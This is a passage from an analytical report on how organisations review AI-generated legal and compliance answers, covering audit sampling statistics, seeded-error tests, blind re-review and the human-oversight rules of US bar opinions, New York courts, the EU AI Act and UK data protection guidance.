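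- An AI reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, and staff check only the flags.
- Staff check the flags first, then carry out ordinary reviews of cases without flags, starting with the riskiest.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below that level, and flags plus ordinary review brought 26 below it. Ordinary review alone brought 25 below it, but typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

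These results depend on assumed detection rates, because Chohlas-Wood didn't test an actual AI system. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags are real, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. Staff who check every flag would therefore correct 64% of visible errors. The simulation also assumes that an ordinary ten-minute check of one part of a file has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

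The simulated AI can't flag information that nobody reported, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on which types of error Chohlas-Wood let the AI detect. With ordinary review added, the range was 25 to 27.

In compliance work, a provision that the search never retrieved is the equivalent of unreported income. Ordinary review helps only if reviewers look beyond the file, and they need to do so for flagged answers too. In the simulation, staff who checked a flag didn't search the rest of the case. This is one reason the combination removed 55% of the money paid in error in Washington, DC, just short of the 57% needed.

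### A design for one compliance team

The payroll company with a manual on unemployment pay could combine these designs. Suppose its AI writes 1,000 answers a month, each on one question in one state, and 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each have 125 hours a month to check them. These numbers are invented, and the company would need seeded errors to find its real ones.

1. Software checks every citation, quotation and version date. A model from a different company then reads the retrieved text and looks for exceptions, definitions and cross-references that the answer ignores. Together they raise 150 flags, which take the reviewers ten hours to resolve.
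2. A reviewer reads the question and the statute, fills in the checklist, and only then opens the AI's answer. This takes eight minutes per answer, or 133 hours in all.
3. For 200 high-stakes answers, the other reviewer searches the code and writes an answer without seeing the AI's or the colleague's. At 25 minutes each, this takes 83 hours, plus ten hours to settle disagreements.

The company selects the 200 by topic, including rules that decide whether someone gets paid and laws that changed in the past year. The 200 contain 20 of the 100 errors.

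| Type of error | Made by the AI | Left after software | Left after first reviewer | Left after independent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misquotation | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misread exception or definition | 30 | 25 | 10 | 9 |
| Old law or wrong state | 20 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Omitted provision | 30 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 35 | 30 |

The team catches 70% of the errors overall and 18 of the 20 in the high-stakes answers. More than half of the errors it misses are omissions, mostly in answers that got no independent search.

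Step 3 takes 93 hours and catches only five errors, but its independent search finds three omissions in the answers where a mistake would do the most harm. If the company dropped this step, it could use the time to make each first review five or six minutes longer. That would probably catch more misread exceptions, but a longer look at the same text might find none of the three omissions.

Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight has to be someone's explicit job. The company should also name a person to look for patterns in the errors. If the same provision is missing from several states' answers, fixing the search will do more good than correcting each answer.

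The design uses 236 of the 250 available hours, so it can't handle a large increase in volume. If the AI wrote 3,000 answers a month, resolving the flags would take 30 hours. With the independent searches still limited to 200 answers, the reviewers would have time for about 950 first reviews. They should start with the high-stakes answers, then review flagged answers and answers to questions that have caused errors before, and keep some time for answers without flags. About 2,000 answers would go into the manual with no human review.

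## What audit sampling can and cannot show

If the payroll company publishes about 2,000 answers a month that nobody has read, it can estimate how many are wrong by having someone check a random sample very carefully and assuming that the rest contain errors at about the same rate. Audit sampling can also show how well the reviewers do on the answers they read, but that requires a different sample.

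### The AI's errors and the reviewers' misses

To estimate the AI's error rate, an auditor has to sample its answers before reviewers correct them. A sample from the finished manual estimates the share of answers that are still wrong after review, which depends on both how often the AI errs and how many of its errors the reviewers catch. If 1.5% of the answers in the manual are wrong, the AI may have been wrong 5% of the time with reviewers catching 70% of its errors, or wrong 1.5% of the time with reviewers catching none.

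Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, an auditor who finds no mistakes in a company's accounts can't conclude that the company's internal checks work. The auditor has to test the checks directly. For a compliance team, testing reviewers directly means giving them work with known errors or having someone else reread what they approved.

### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose an auditor checks *n* random answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 answers, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 would therefore be surprising if the AI were wrong 1% of the time or more, and statisticians say that it supports an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general,

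**upper limit on the error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

How much an audit can show depends on the number of answers checked, not the percentage. A rule to audit 5% of outputs therefore provides weaker evidence when there are fewer outputs. With 1,000 answers, reviewers check only 50, and finding no errors in those 50 is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%.

Lijo uses this formula to work out when a team can stop checking. If checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 0.85%, the team must first audit 352 answers on the same kind of task and find no errors. Where an escaped error uses up 100 hours and the threshold is about 0.08%, the team needs about 3,600 error-free audits. That is more than the payroll company's monthly output, so a sample could hardly ever justify leaving its high-stakes answers unread.

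Financial auditors often use smaller samples because they tolerate more failures. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a control might accept staff departing from it 5% of the time, or possibly less, while an auditor with other evidence might accept 10% or more. By the formula above, 59 clean items would be enough for the 5% rate and 29 for the 10% rate. A compliance team shouldn't borrow these percentages, because a misread statute is already a mistake, whereas a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper.

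### Correcting for auditors who make mistakes

The formula assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sample, but the PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement. If auditors catch 70% of errors, finding none in 300 answers supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 1.4%. To support a limit of 1%, they would need to check about 430 answers and find no errors. If they find errors in 2% of answers at the same catch rate, the best estimate of the true error rate is 2% ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9%.

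Auditors may also mark correct answers as wrong. The answers they mark then include both real errors and false alarms:

observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

**true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)**

If auditors catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 4% of correct answers, an observed error rate of 7.3% implies a true rate of 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Researchers now use it to adjust scores from AI graders.

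The correction needs good estimates of both rates. With the same auditors, an observed rate of 2% would imply an impossible true rate of −3%. Something similar happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one of the two rates rested on only three labelled items and three of four corrected figures fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the correction's denominator is small, which happens when the auditor rejects right and wrong answers almost equally often.

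Removing false alarms takes fairly little work. A second person can reread the statute whenever the auditor objects, which is about 22 times in a sample of 300 answers at an observed objection rate of 7.3%. If the company counts only confirmed errors, it can divide that count by the catch rate to estimate the total number of errors in the sample.

Missed errors are harder to deal with because nobody knows which answers to reread. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI checker that caught only about a fifth of the error patterns in conversations handled by transaction agents. It concludes that a near-zero error rate reported by such a checker is uninformative. A company that uses one AI to audit another should therefore measure the auditor's catch rate before relying on a clean report.

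### Dividing the sample

A company usually wants to check some answers more closely than others. It can sort the answers into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and to sample from the rest. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the results from one stratum apply only to that stratum.

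Suppose the payroll company's AI writes 3,000 answers, its reviewers check 950, and an auditor then samples 300 of the finished answers:

| Group (invented figures) | Answers | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated errors in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, reviewed | 200 | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Others, reviewed | 750 | 75 | 3 | 30 |
| Not reviewed | 2,050 | 125 | 10 | 164 |
| Total | 3,000 | 300 | 16 | 200 |

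The estimate is 200 errors, or 6.7% of the answers, with a margin of roughly 100 errors either way. Dividing 16 by 300 gives 5.3%, which is too low because the unread answers have the most errors and the auditor checked relatively few of them. The estimate also excludes any errors the auditor missed.

If the company cared only about the total, it should divide the sample in proportion to

**answers in the group × √(p × (1 − p))**

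where *p* is a rough guess at the group's error rate. With the rates in the table, that means auditing 14, 60 and 226 answers, and the margin shrinks to about 80. But 14 answers would reveal very little about the high-stakes group, where errors do the most harm, so the less efficient division may be the better one.

The auditor also needs a rule for answers that are hard to check. Under IAASA's standard, an auditor who can't test an item by any suitable method must count it as an error. Without such a rule, an auditor could replace every sampled answer that depended on an unobtainable regulation, which would make the AI look better than it is.

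### Why some of the sample must come from unflagged answers

It is tempting to spend the whole audit on answers that software has flagged, since those contain the most errors per hour of reading. But then nobody finds out what the flag misses. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relationship:

**error rate among unflagged outputs = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors flagged) ÷ (1 − share of outputs flagged)**

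Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a flag picks out 10% of its outputs, which contain 60% of the errors. Then 2.2% of the unflagged outputs are wrong. If a random sample of the unflagged outputs showed that 4.4% were wrong instead, the flag would be finding only about 20% of the errors.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) describes a case in which the unflagged group contained many errors. Four language models read passages from 15,600 annual reports of US companies and recorded whether each report stated a numerical debt covenant, such as a promise to lenders to keep debt below four times earnings. A common way to save labour is to have a person check only the documents on which the models disagree. Gun instead sorted the reports into six groups, mainly by how the models had answered, and had two stronger models read 420 of the reports in full.

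About 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no covenant did contain one. Reviewers who saw only the reports on which the models disagreed would have missed these errors. The errors were much more common where the company had attached a debt agreement (11 of the 60 sampled) than where it hadn't (5 of 120). Gun traced all 16 to rules that the four models shared. In one report, the covenant ran across a page break. All four models extracted it correctly, but their quotations left out the page number, so the software couldn't match them to the text and discarded all four.

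The 5% rate depends on a broad definition of a covenant. Half of the 16 misses involved clauses that Gun counted as covenants but the models' instructions didn't ask them to record as such. On a narrow definition, the rate was about 1%. The auditors were also language models. Gun settled their disagreements by hand, but the auditors could still share blind spots.

### Sampling the law as well as the answers

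Sampling the AI's answers is a poor way to find what the AI left out. Similarly, the PCAOB says that an auditor who suspects a company has failed to record some sales can't find them by sampling recorded sales, and might sample shipping documents instead.

The payroll company's equivalent is the statute book. An auditor can draw random sections from the unemployment chapters of state codes and check whether the manual covers each relevant one. This is slow because many sections will be irrelevant, and it won't find an exception elsewhere in the code. But it is the only sample discussed here that doesn't start from the AI's output.

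Audits of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, also look beyond the existing file. According to Chohlas-Wood, state administrators draw a random sample of households every month, and state auditors then reinterview those households and collect new information about their circumstances. An auditor who only reread the case file would have little chance of finding income that nobody had reported.

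### Planting errors to test reviewers

The most direct way to measure reviewers' catch rate is to plant known mistakes, or seeded errors, among real outputs. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If the same reviewers then find errors in 2% of an audit sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 3.6%, because they miss some errors and their exact catch rate is uncertain. Sampling error would widen that range further.

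The mix of error types in a test can affect the measured catch rate more than the number of errors does. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of invented citations and 30% of omissions. They would catch 78% of the errors in a test with 40 invented citations and ten omissions, but 42% if those numbers were reversed. A manager could get almost any rate in between by choosing the mix.

Severity has a similar effect. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found that almost every AI review system caught a larger share of the more blatant ones. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

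Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. All the AI review systems in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had written into papers. The researchers suspect that unnatural wording gave some of the contradictions away. Such wording would probably help human reviewers spot planted errors too.

Seeding can also make reviewers more alert. If the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and the company plants another 50, the error rate rises from 2% to nearly 7%, and people tend to find a larger share of errors when errors are more common. It is better to plant a few each week, use real mistakes from past audits, and report each type of error separately. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss, or they will end up in the manual as incorrect statements of law.

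### Rereading without the earlier verdict

Blind re-review doesn't need artificial errors, because the second expert checks real outputs. Hiding the earlier verdict helps because people tend to move towards a verdict they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this weakness in its own method, because its form showed the AI's verdict to the people checking it.

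Lawyers already have a detailed model for this in electronic discovery, the search for relevant documents in a lawsuit. An order of the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), sets out how to test a search that used software. The party handing over documents draws three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review marked as relevant
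- 500 that a person marked as irrelevant
- 2,000 that the software excluded, so that nobody read them

The party mixes all 3,000 documents together, and a lawyer who knows the case judges each one without knowing which group it came from. The party then scales the results up to the full groups to estimate what share of the relevant documents the review found.

Suppose the review marked 100,000 documents as relevant, and the lawyer checks 500 of them and agrees about 450. People rejected another 50,000, and the lawyer finds 25 relevant documents in a sample of 500. The software excluded 850,000, and the lawyer finds 40 relevant documents in a sample of 2,000. The review therefore found about 90,000 relevant documents and missed about 19,500, including 2,500 that people rejected and 17,000 that the software excluded. That means it found about 82% of the relevant documents. Only about 2% of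 the documents the software excluded were relevant, but those 17,000 make up most of what the review missed.

Under the order, a result of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the decision also depends on what the missing documents contain. The order requires a similar test when people review the documents without software. This is a sensible precaution, but few compliance departments seem to take it with their own staff.

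A compliance team can adapt the method to measure its catch rate. Suppose reviewers reject 80 of 1,000 answers, and a second reviewer, who doesn't know their decisions, confirms that 70 of those were wrong. The second reviewer also checks a random 230 of the 920 approved answers and finds ten errors, which implies about 40 among all 920. The first reviewers therefore caught 70 of an estimated 110 errors, or 64%.

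This figure is too high if the second reviewer also misses errors. If the second reviewer catches only 70% of the errors left in the approved answers, those answers actually contain about 57 errors, and the first reviewers' catch rate falls to 55%. It falls further if both reviewers rely on the same outdated copy of the law, because the second will then approve the same wrong answers as the first.

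### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two people who check the same answers independently can provide an estimate of what both of them missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The first person found 24 of the second person's 30, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 40 errors are 80% of the total, there are 50:

**total errors ≈ errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both**

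Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four remain. This method is capture-recapture, which is used to count fish and gave the earlier estimate of how many provisions both STARA and the attorneys missed. Software engineers have used it for decades to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked proof.

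The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to catch. In law this is rarely true, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of 200 easy errors and 100 hard ones, two reviewers each catch 210. Both catch about 185 of the same errors, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 239, of which they have found about 235. They would conclude that they had missed three or four errors, when they had missed about 64.

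AI checkers have this problem too. Gun compared 12 models with a reference reader on 500 documents. Pairs of models disagreed with the reader on the same document 2.4 to 10.4 times as often as they would have if their disagreements had been unrelated. The reader's own mistakes caused some of this overlap, but correcting the seven that Gun identified hardly changed the typical figure of about 5.5.

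False alarms make the estimate too high. If six of the first person's 40 errors weren't errors, the estimate should be 34 × 30 ÷ 24, or about 43, instead of 50. Ecologists have the same problem with "ghost" animals, which appear when a mistake in a genetic test makes one animal look like a new one that is never caught again. A team can remove false alarms by confirming each error before counting it. It can do little about shared blind spots, which make the estimate too low, except choose reviewers with different training and sources, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

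### Can statistics apply to a generated document?

Williams argues that these methods don't carry over to generative AI. A generated document is "a particular writing" and not one of a population of similar items, so a verdict on one document doesn't generalise to the next. Williams says that sampling works in electronic discovery because the set of documents is fixed, experts can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard the review has to meet is itself a rate.

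The payroll company's answers have the first two properties. They are a fixed set of 3,000 short answers to standard questions, all from the same system, and an expert can settle most of them by searching one state's code. The third property partly holds, because the company can accept a low error rate in minor answers but probably not in rules that decide whether someone gets paid, so it has people read all of those. Sampling therefore works for most of the answers, even though an AI wrote them all.

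Williams's objection is right about a one-off memo. If a client asks whether a new statute covers its contractors, the firm has no other answers to the same question to sample. Williams also gives a good reason not to treat all of the tool's past memos as the population. A lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents may have no useful record to rely on when asking it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones. Finding the right answer to check a memo against can also take as much work as writing the memo.

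A firm that produces 40 memos with 25 citations each can sample the 1,000 citations to estimate how often the tool misquotes a source, but the firm won't learn from this whether the memos' arguments are sound.

Williams also wants measured failure rates for each legal task, which requires treating different outputs of the same task as comparable. So the dispute is over how similar the outputs have to be. A measured rate describes the system, not any single answer. An error rate of 1% may justify publishing 2,000 minor answers, but it is little help to someone whose benefits depend on one of them.

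### One mistake repeated many times

Errors in statutory work often come in groups. If the company's 3,000 answers cover 60 questions in each of 50 states, one misread definition can make 50 answers wrong.

This matters when an auditor takes a shortcut. It is quicker to check six questions for all 50 states than to check 300 unrelated answers, because the auditor has to learn only six topics. But if the AI tends to get a question right everywhere or wrong everywhere, the auditor has really checked six things. Six clean questions support only an error rate below about 39%. More generally,

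**effective sample size = answers audited ÷ (1 + (answers per question − 1) × correlation)**

where the correlation measures how strongly errors on the same question go together. With 50 answers on each of six questions and a correlation of 0.2, an audit of 300 answers is worth about 28 independent ones.

Drawing the 300 at random from all 3,000 solves the problem for that month. If the AI got a question wrong in every state, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of those answers. But the sample is weaker evidence about next month, when the AI will have 60 new definitions to interpret. If errors always affect whole questions, a clean sample that covers all 60 of this month's questions is evidence only that the error rate for new ones is below about 5%. Researchers allow for this kind of grouping when they calculate margins of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI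 reviewers* (2026), for example, resampled whole scientific papers instead of treating each pair of review comments as separate evidence.

Grouped errors also change what an auditor should do after finding one. IAASA notes that when errors share a feature, the auditor may decide to identify and check every item with that feature. In Gun's study, a single rule discarded covenants that the models had labelled as belonging to something other than debt, which wrongly turned at least 50 reports negative. Correcting one of those reports without checking for others affected by the same rule would have left at least 49 wrong.

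Managers may prefer to call such an error an anomaly. IAASA allows auditors to treat it as one only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that the error doesn't affect the rest of the population.

### When an audit result expires

An audit describes the system that produced the sample, under the law in force at the time. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control only if they verify that the control hasn't changed since and that the company's controls over program changes still work. It also warns that a control may depend on other data. For example, a program that calculates interest may need an accurate table of rates.

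As Williams puts it, an unchanged tool can begin giving stale answers. For an AI that reads statutes, this can happen when the legal code changes. If Vermont amends section 1423, an answer that passed last month's audit may now be wrong. The company then has to repeat only the part of the audit that depends on the amended section.

A new model is more serious because it may change any answer. Many companies rent their model from a vendor and may not notice an update. The PCAOB requires an auditor who relies on an old test of an outside provider to ask whether anything has changed since. A compliance team could write the same duty into its contract with the vendor.

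Even an unchanged language model is less predictable than a program that calculates interest. When Gun ran one model twice with the same settings on 500 reports, it gave different results for 2.8% of them.

The company can save some work by keeping its audited answers. If it runs the new model on the same 300 questions and 280 answers have the same meaning as before, the auditor needs to reread only the other 20, provided the law hasn't changed. Rereading only those 20 won't catch errors the auditor missed the first time, and the results will be misleading if anyone has used the 300 questions to tune the new system. The company should also retest its reviewers, because a catch rate measured on the old model's mistakes may not hold for the new model's.

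## What law and regulators count as human review

None of the main rules on human review requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, though it could do so with planted errors or blind re-review. Most of these rules don't apply to an internal tool that interprets regulations. They cover lawyers' work, papers filed in court, AI that the EU classes as high-risk, or automated decisions about individual people. A company's breach of a statute is usually still a breach when an AI's misreading caused it, but the company can largely choose how to check the AI's reading.

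### Rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, interprets the association's model rules of conduct. It isn't binding by itself, but state bars draw on it. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check AI output depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts needn't read them all after testing the tool on a smaller batch and finding the summaries accurate. The opinion also allows less checking of tools designed for legal work, particularly where the lawyer's "prior experience" gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

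The contract example is audit sampling, although the opinion doesn't specify how large the batch must be. A lawyer who checks 20 summaries and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 14%. Prior experience is weaker evidence, because an error the lawyer never noticed counts as a success. An article in the National Law Review calls the passage on prior experience wrong and notes that the Mississippi Bar copied it word for word into Opinion 267. That criticism seems fair because, unlike a large enough test on the same kind of task, a general feeling that the tool has worked well is not a good reason to check less.

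Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification too expensive:

- decline the task
- do without the tool
- use the tool only for parts of the task where its reliability is known and the lawyer can verify the result
- verify everything anyway
- verify what they can and accept the remaining risk

A thin review layer usually means adopting the last option as a policy. Williams thinks the professional duties permit all five options, though some may still leave the lawyer liable.

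New York's rule is newer and narrower. Part 161 of the state's court rules, in force since 1 June 2026, allows lawyers and litigants to use AI in court papers without telling the court. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) also contains a model rule that individual courts may adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did the review and that the paper contains nothing fabricated. The court can impose sanctions if either statement is false.

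The signature also certifies that the filing contains no invented material, so a lawyer can't comply just by showing that they read it. But the certification covers only invented material, which is the easiest kind of error to catch. A brief that accurately quotes a real statute but leaves out its exception contains nothing invented. Older rules against false statements and frivolous arguments still apply, but an honest misreading of a statute may not violate them.

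Part 161 applies only to documents prepared for a court, so it doesn't cover the payroll company's manual. Opinion 512 could matter if an in-house lawyer relies on the AI to advise the company. It doesn't directly concern a compliance analyst who isn't a lawyer, although a lawyer who supervises the analyst has duties of their own.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's main provision on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

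Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Its only numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

These requirements do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Operators of systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

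The uses listed in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The list also includes AI that helps a court research and interpret the law, so a tool like the Los Angeles court's would probably be high-risk in Europe. The same software normally wouldn't be high-risk in a compliance department, because comparing regulations with a company's own policies isn't a listed use.

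One part of the Act does apply to the compliance department. Article 4, which the European Union rewrote in the July amendment, requires every organisation that uses AI at work to take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy". The organisation doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, so it could comply by running a suitable course without testing whether its reviewers catch more errors afterwards.

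Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it cause automation bias. A provider can warn reviewers about the bias, but the employer decides how many outputs each reviewer gets. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, but it doesn't mention time.

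Laux and Ruschemeier also see problems in enforcing a duty to make people aware of a bias. Even where a regulator can prove that people are aware of it, awareness may not help much. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had AI training, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software alone makes about a person, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a human, so regulators have to decide when that involvement is genuine.

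In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million under Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no human review, and that Uber has appealed. Some of the suspensions were permanent, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The case shows that having no review can be very expensive, but because no human was involved, it is little guide to how good a review must be.

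The UK has put more detail into its test. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The UK data protection regulator explains this phrase in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect
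- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic and limits
- consider the data and other factors behind the decision

Reviewers should check every decision about a person. The ICO says ad hoc spot-checking isn't enough, because it leaves some decisions unchecked. Auditing a random 5% of decisions would be inadequate for the same reason, however well designed the sample.

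Such an arrangement can still be legal. UK law allows solely automated decisions, with tighter restrictions where they use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes them must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. So a firm can choose between reviewing every decision and providing these safeguards. Even if it reviews every decision, its reviewers may still miss many errors.

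This guidance is a draft from March 2026. It will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

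Rules on automated decisions about people don't cover an AI that only writes a compliance manual. They may apply once software uses the manual to decide, for example, how much a British employer deducts from someone's final pay. The ICO makes an exception for simple rules that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An AI's unreviewed reading of a statute would be hard to fit into that exception, because no person set the rule.

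Even a reviewer who carefully checks each deduction would probably look at the worker's hours and pay without rereading the statute. If the AI misread an exception, every deduction based on it could therefore pass review.

### Guidance on checking the reviewers

Some non-binding guidance comes closer to addressing whether review works. In *Human review*, part of a toolkit for data protection audits, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time. The ICO also expects them to document a sampling method and target accuracy rates, and to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason. The accuracy targets apply to the AI's output, not to the reviewers.

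The toolkit's optional measures include "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to see whether reviewers' input is meaningful. This is very similar to planting errors. Of the rules and guidance discussed here, it comes closest to measuring a catch rate, but it has no pass mark.

New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation tells regulators to periodically review how their staff engage with AI, as well as how the AI performs. It also tells them to design reviews that make people question an output instead of just confirming it. The advice doesn't specify what to measure, but regulators could sensibly track the time reviewers spend, the sources they open and how well they catch planted errors. The advice is aimed at regulators using AI in their own work, not at the companies they regulate.

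The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a process is automated if staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, even if a person makes the final decision. It also says that reviewers need enough time, and that how much depends on the task. Confirming that a photo shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Similarly, confirming a quotation is quicker than deciding what it means. The EDPS presents this as practical advice rather than an interpretation of the law.

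Of the guidance discussed here, FINRA's 2026 oversight report is the most relevant to internal compliance tools, but it only suggests that brokerage firms consider human review.

| Rule or guidance | Measured catch rate | Enough time | Power to override | Signature or record | Covers an internal tool that reads regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | No | Effort should fit the tool and task | Assumed | No new one | Only through a lawyer's duties |
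| New York's model rule | No | "Careful" review, no minimum | Assumed | Signature | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | Yes | None in this article | Normally no |
| UK draft guidance | No | Not specified | Yes | Record of each person's involvement | Only if it makes significant decisions about people |
| UK audit toolkit | Optional test of reviewers | Yes | Yes | Log of overrides | Aimed at AI that uses personal data |
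| New Zealand guidance | Review of reviewers' behaviour, no rate | Not specified | Yes | Record of the AI's role | Only in a regulator's own work |

### What the records can prove

A review can satisfy most of these rules and still catch few errors, because a certificate shows only that the review took place. A committee of the New York State Bar Association seems to have noticed this problem. According to Williams, it questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand, but still told them to vet tools for reliability.

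An override log contains more information than a signature, but the total number of overrides is weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the hypothetical team that catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 4% of correct outputs would override about 7.3% of all outputs. Someone who rejected 7.3% of outputs at random would have the same total but catch only about 7.3% of the errors.

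Someone could use the reasons in the log to tell the difference by rereading the statutes and checking whether the objections were right. They would also have to reread some approved outputs to find errors the reviewer missed. The compliance record could then be used as evidence of a catch rate.

### Who should answer for a missed error

The case for holding reviewers personally liable is that they may otherwise check too little. In Lijo's model, if the AI's error rate is 5% and a missed error loses ten hours, the best length for a check is about nine minutes. But suppose the reviewer personally bears only one of those ten hours. If finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, checking saves the reviewer time only when the error rate is above 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. At a 5% error rate, a purely selfish reviewer would therefore approve everything unread. Making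 the reviewer liable for all ten hours would remove that incentive.

A lawyer asked to sign a court paper can also refuse, or can do the work without AI. A compliance analyst may not have those options. If the analyst has six hours to review 180 outputs, or two minutes each, liability would give them a reason to spend nine minutes on each output but not the time to do it. They might protect themselves by rejecting anything that looks slightly odd, which would create more false alarms for their colleagues to resolve.

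This is Elish's moral crumple zone, and the EDPS also warns organisations not to use a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. New York's model rule raises a related fairness problem because people without a lawyer must sign the same certificate, although they are least able to check what the AI wrote.

Critics disagree about whether the law places too little responsibility on AI developers or on the organisations that use their systems. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to those organisations. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. Laux and Ruschemeier, by contrast, think the AI Act's focus on providers neglects the setting in which people use the system.

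Both objections can be right, because different people control different causes of error. The vendor can fix a search tool that keeps missing definitions. The manager decides how many outputs each reviewer gets, and the reviewer decides whether to open the statute. It makes sense to hold each responsible for the part they control. It is fair to discipline a reviewer who had time to open the source and didn't, but mostly not one who missed an exception in a two-minute check.

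### Do sanctions make people more careful?

Courts have mostly punished the person who signed the filing. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case about a filing that cited cases invented by AI. Williams notes that the lawyer in *Withers* was ordered to take courses on AI tools.

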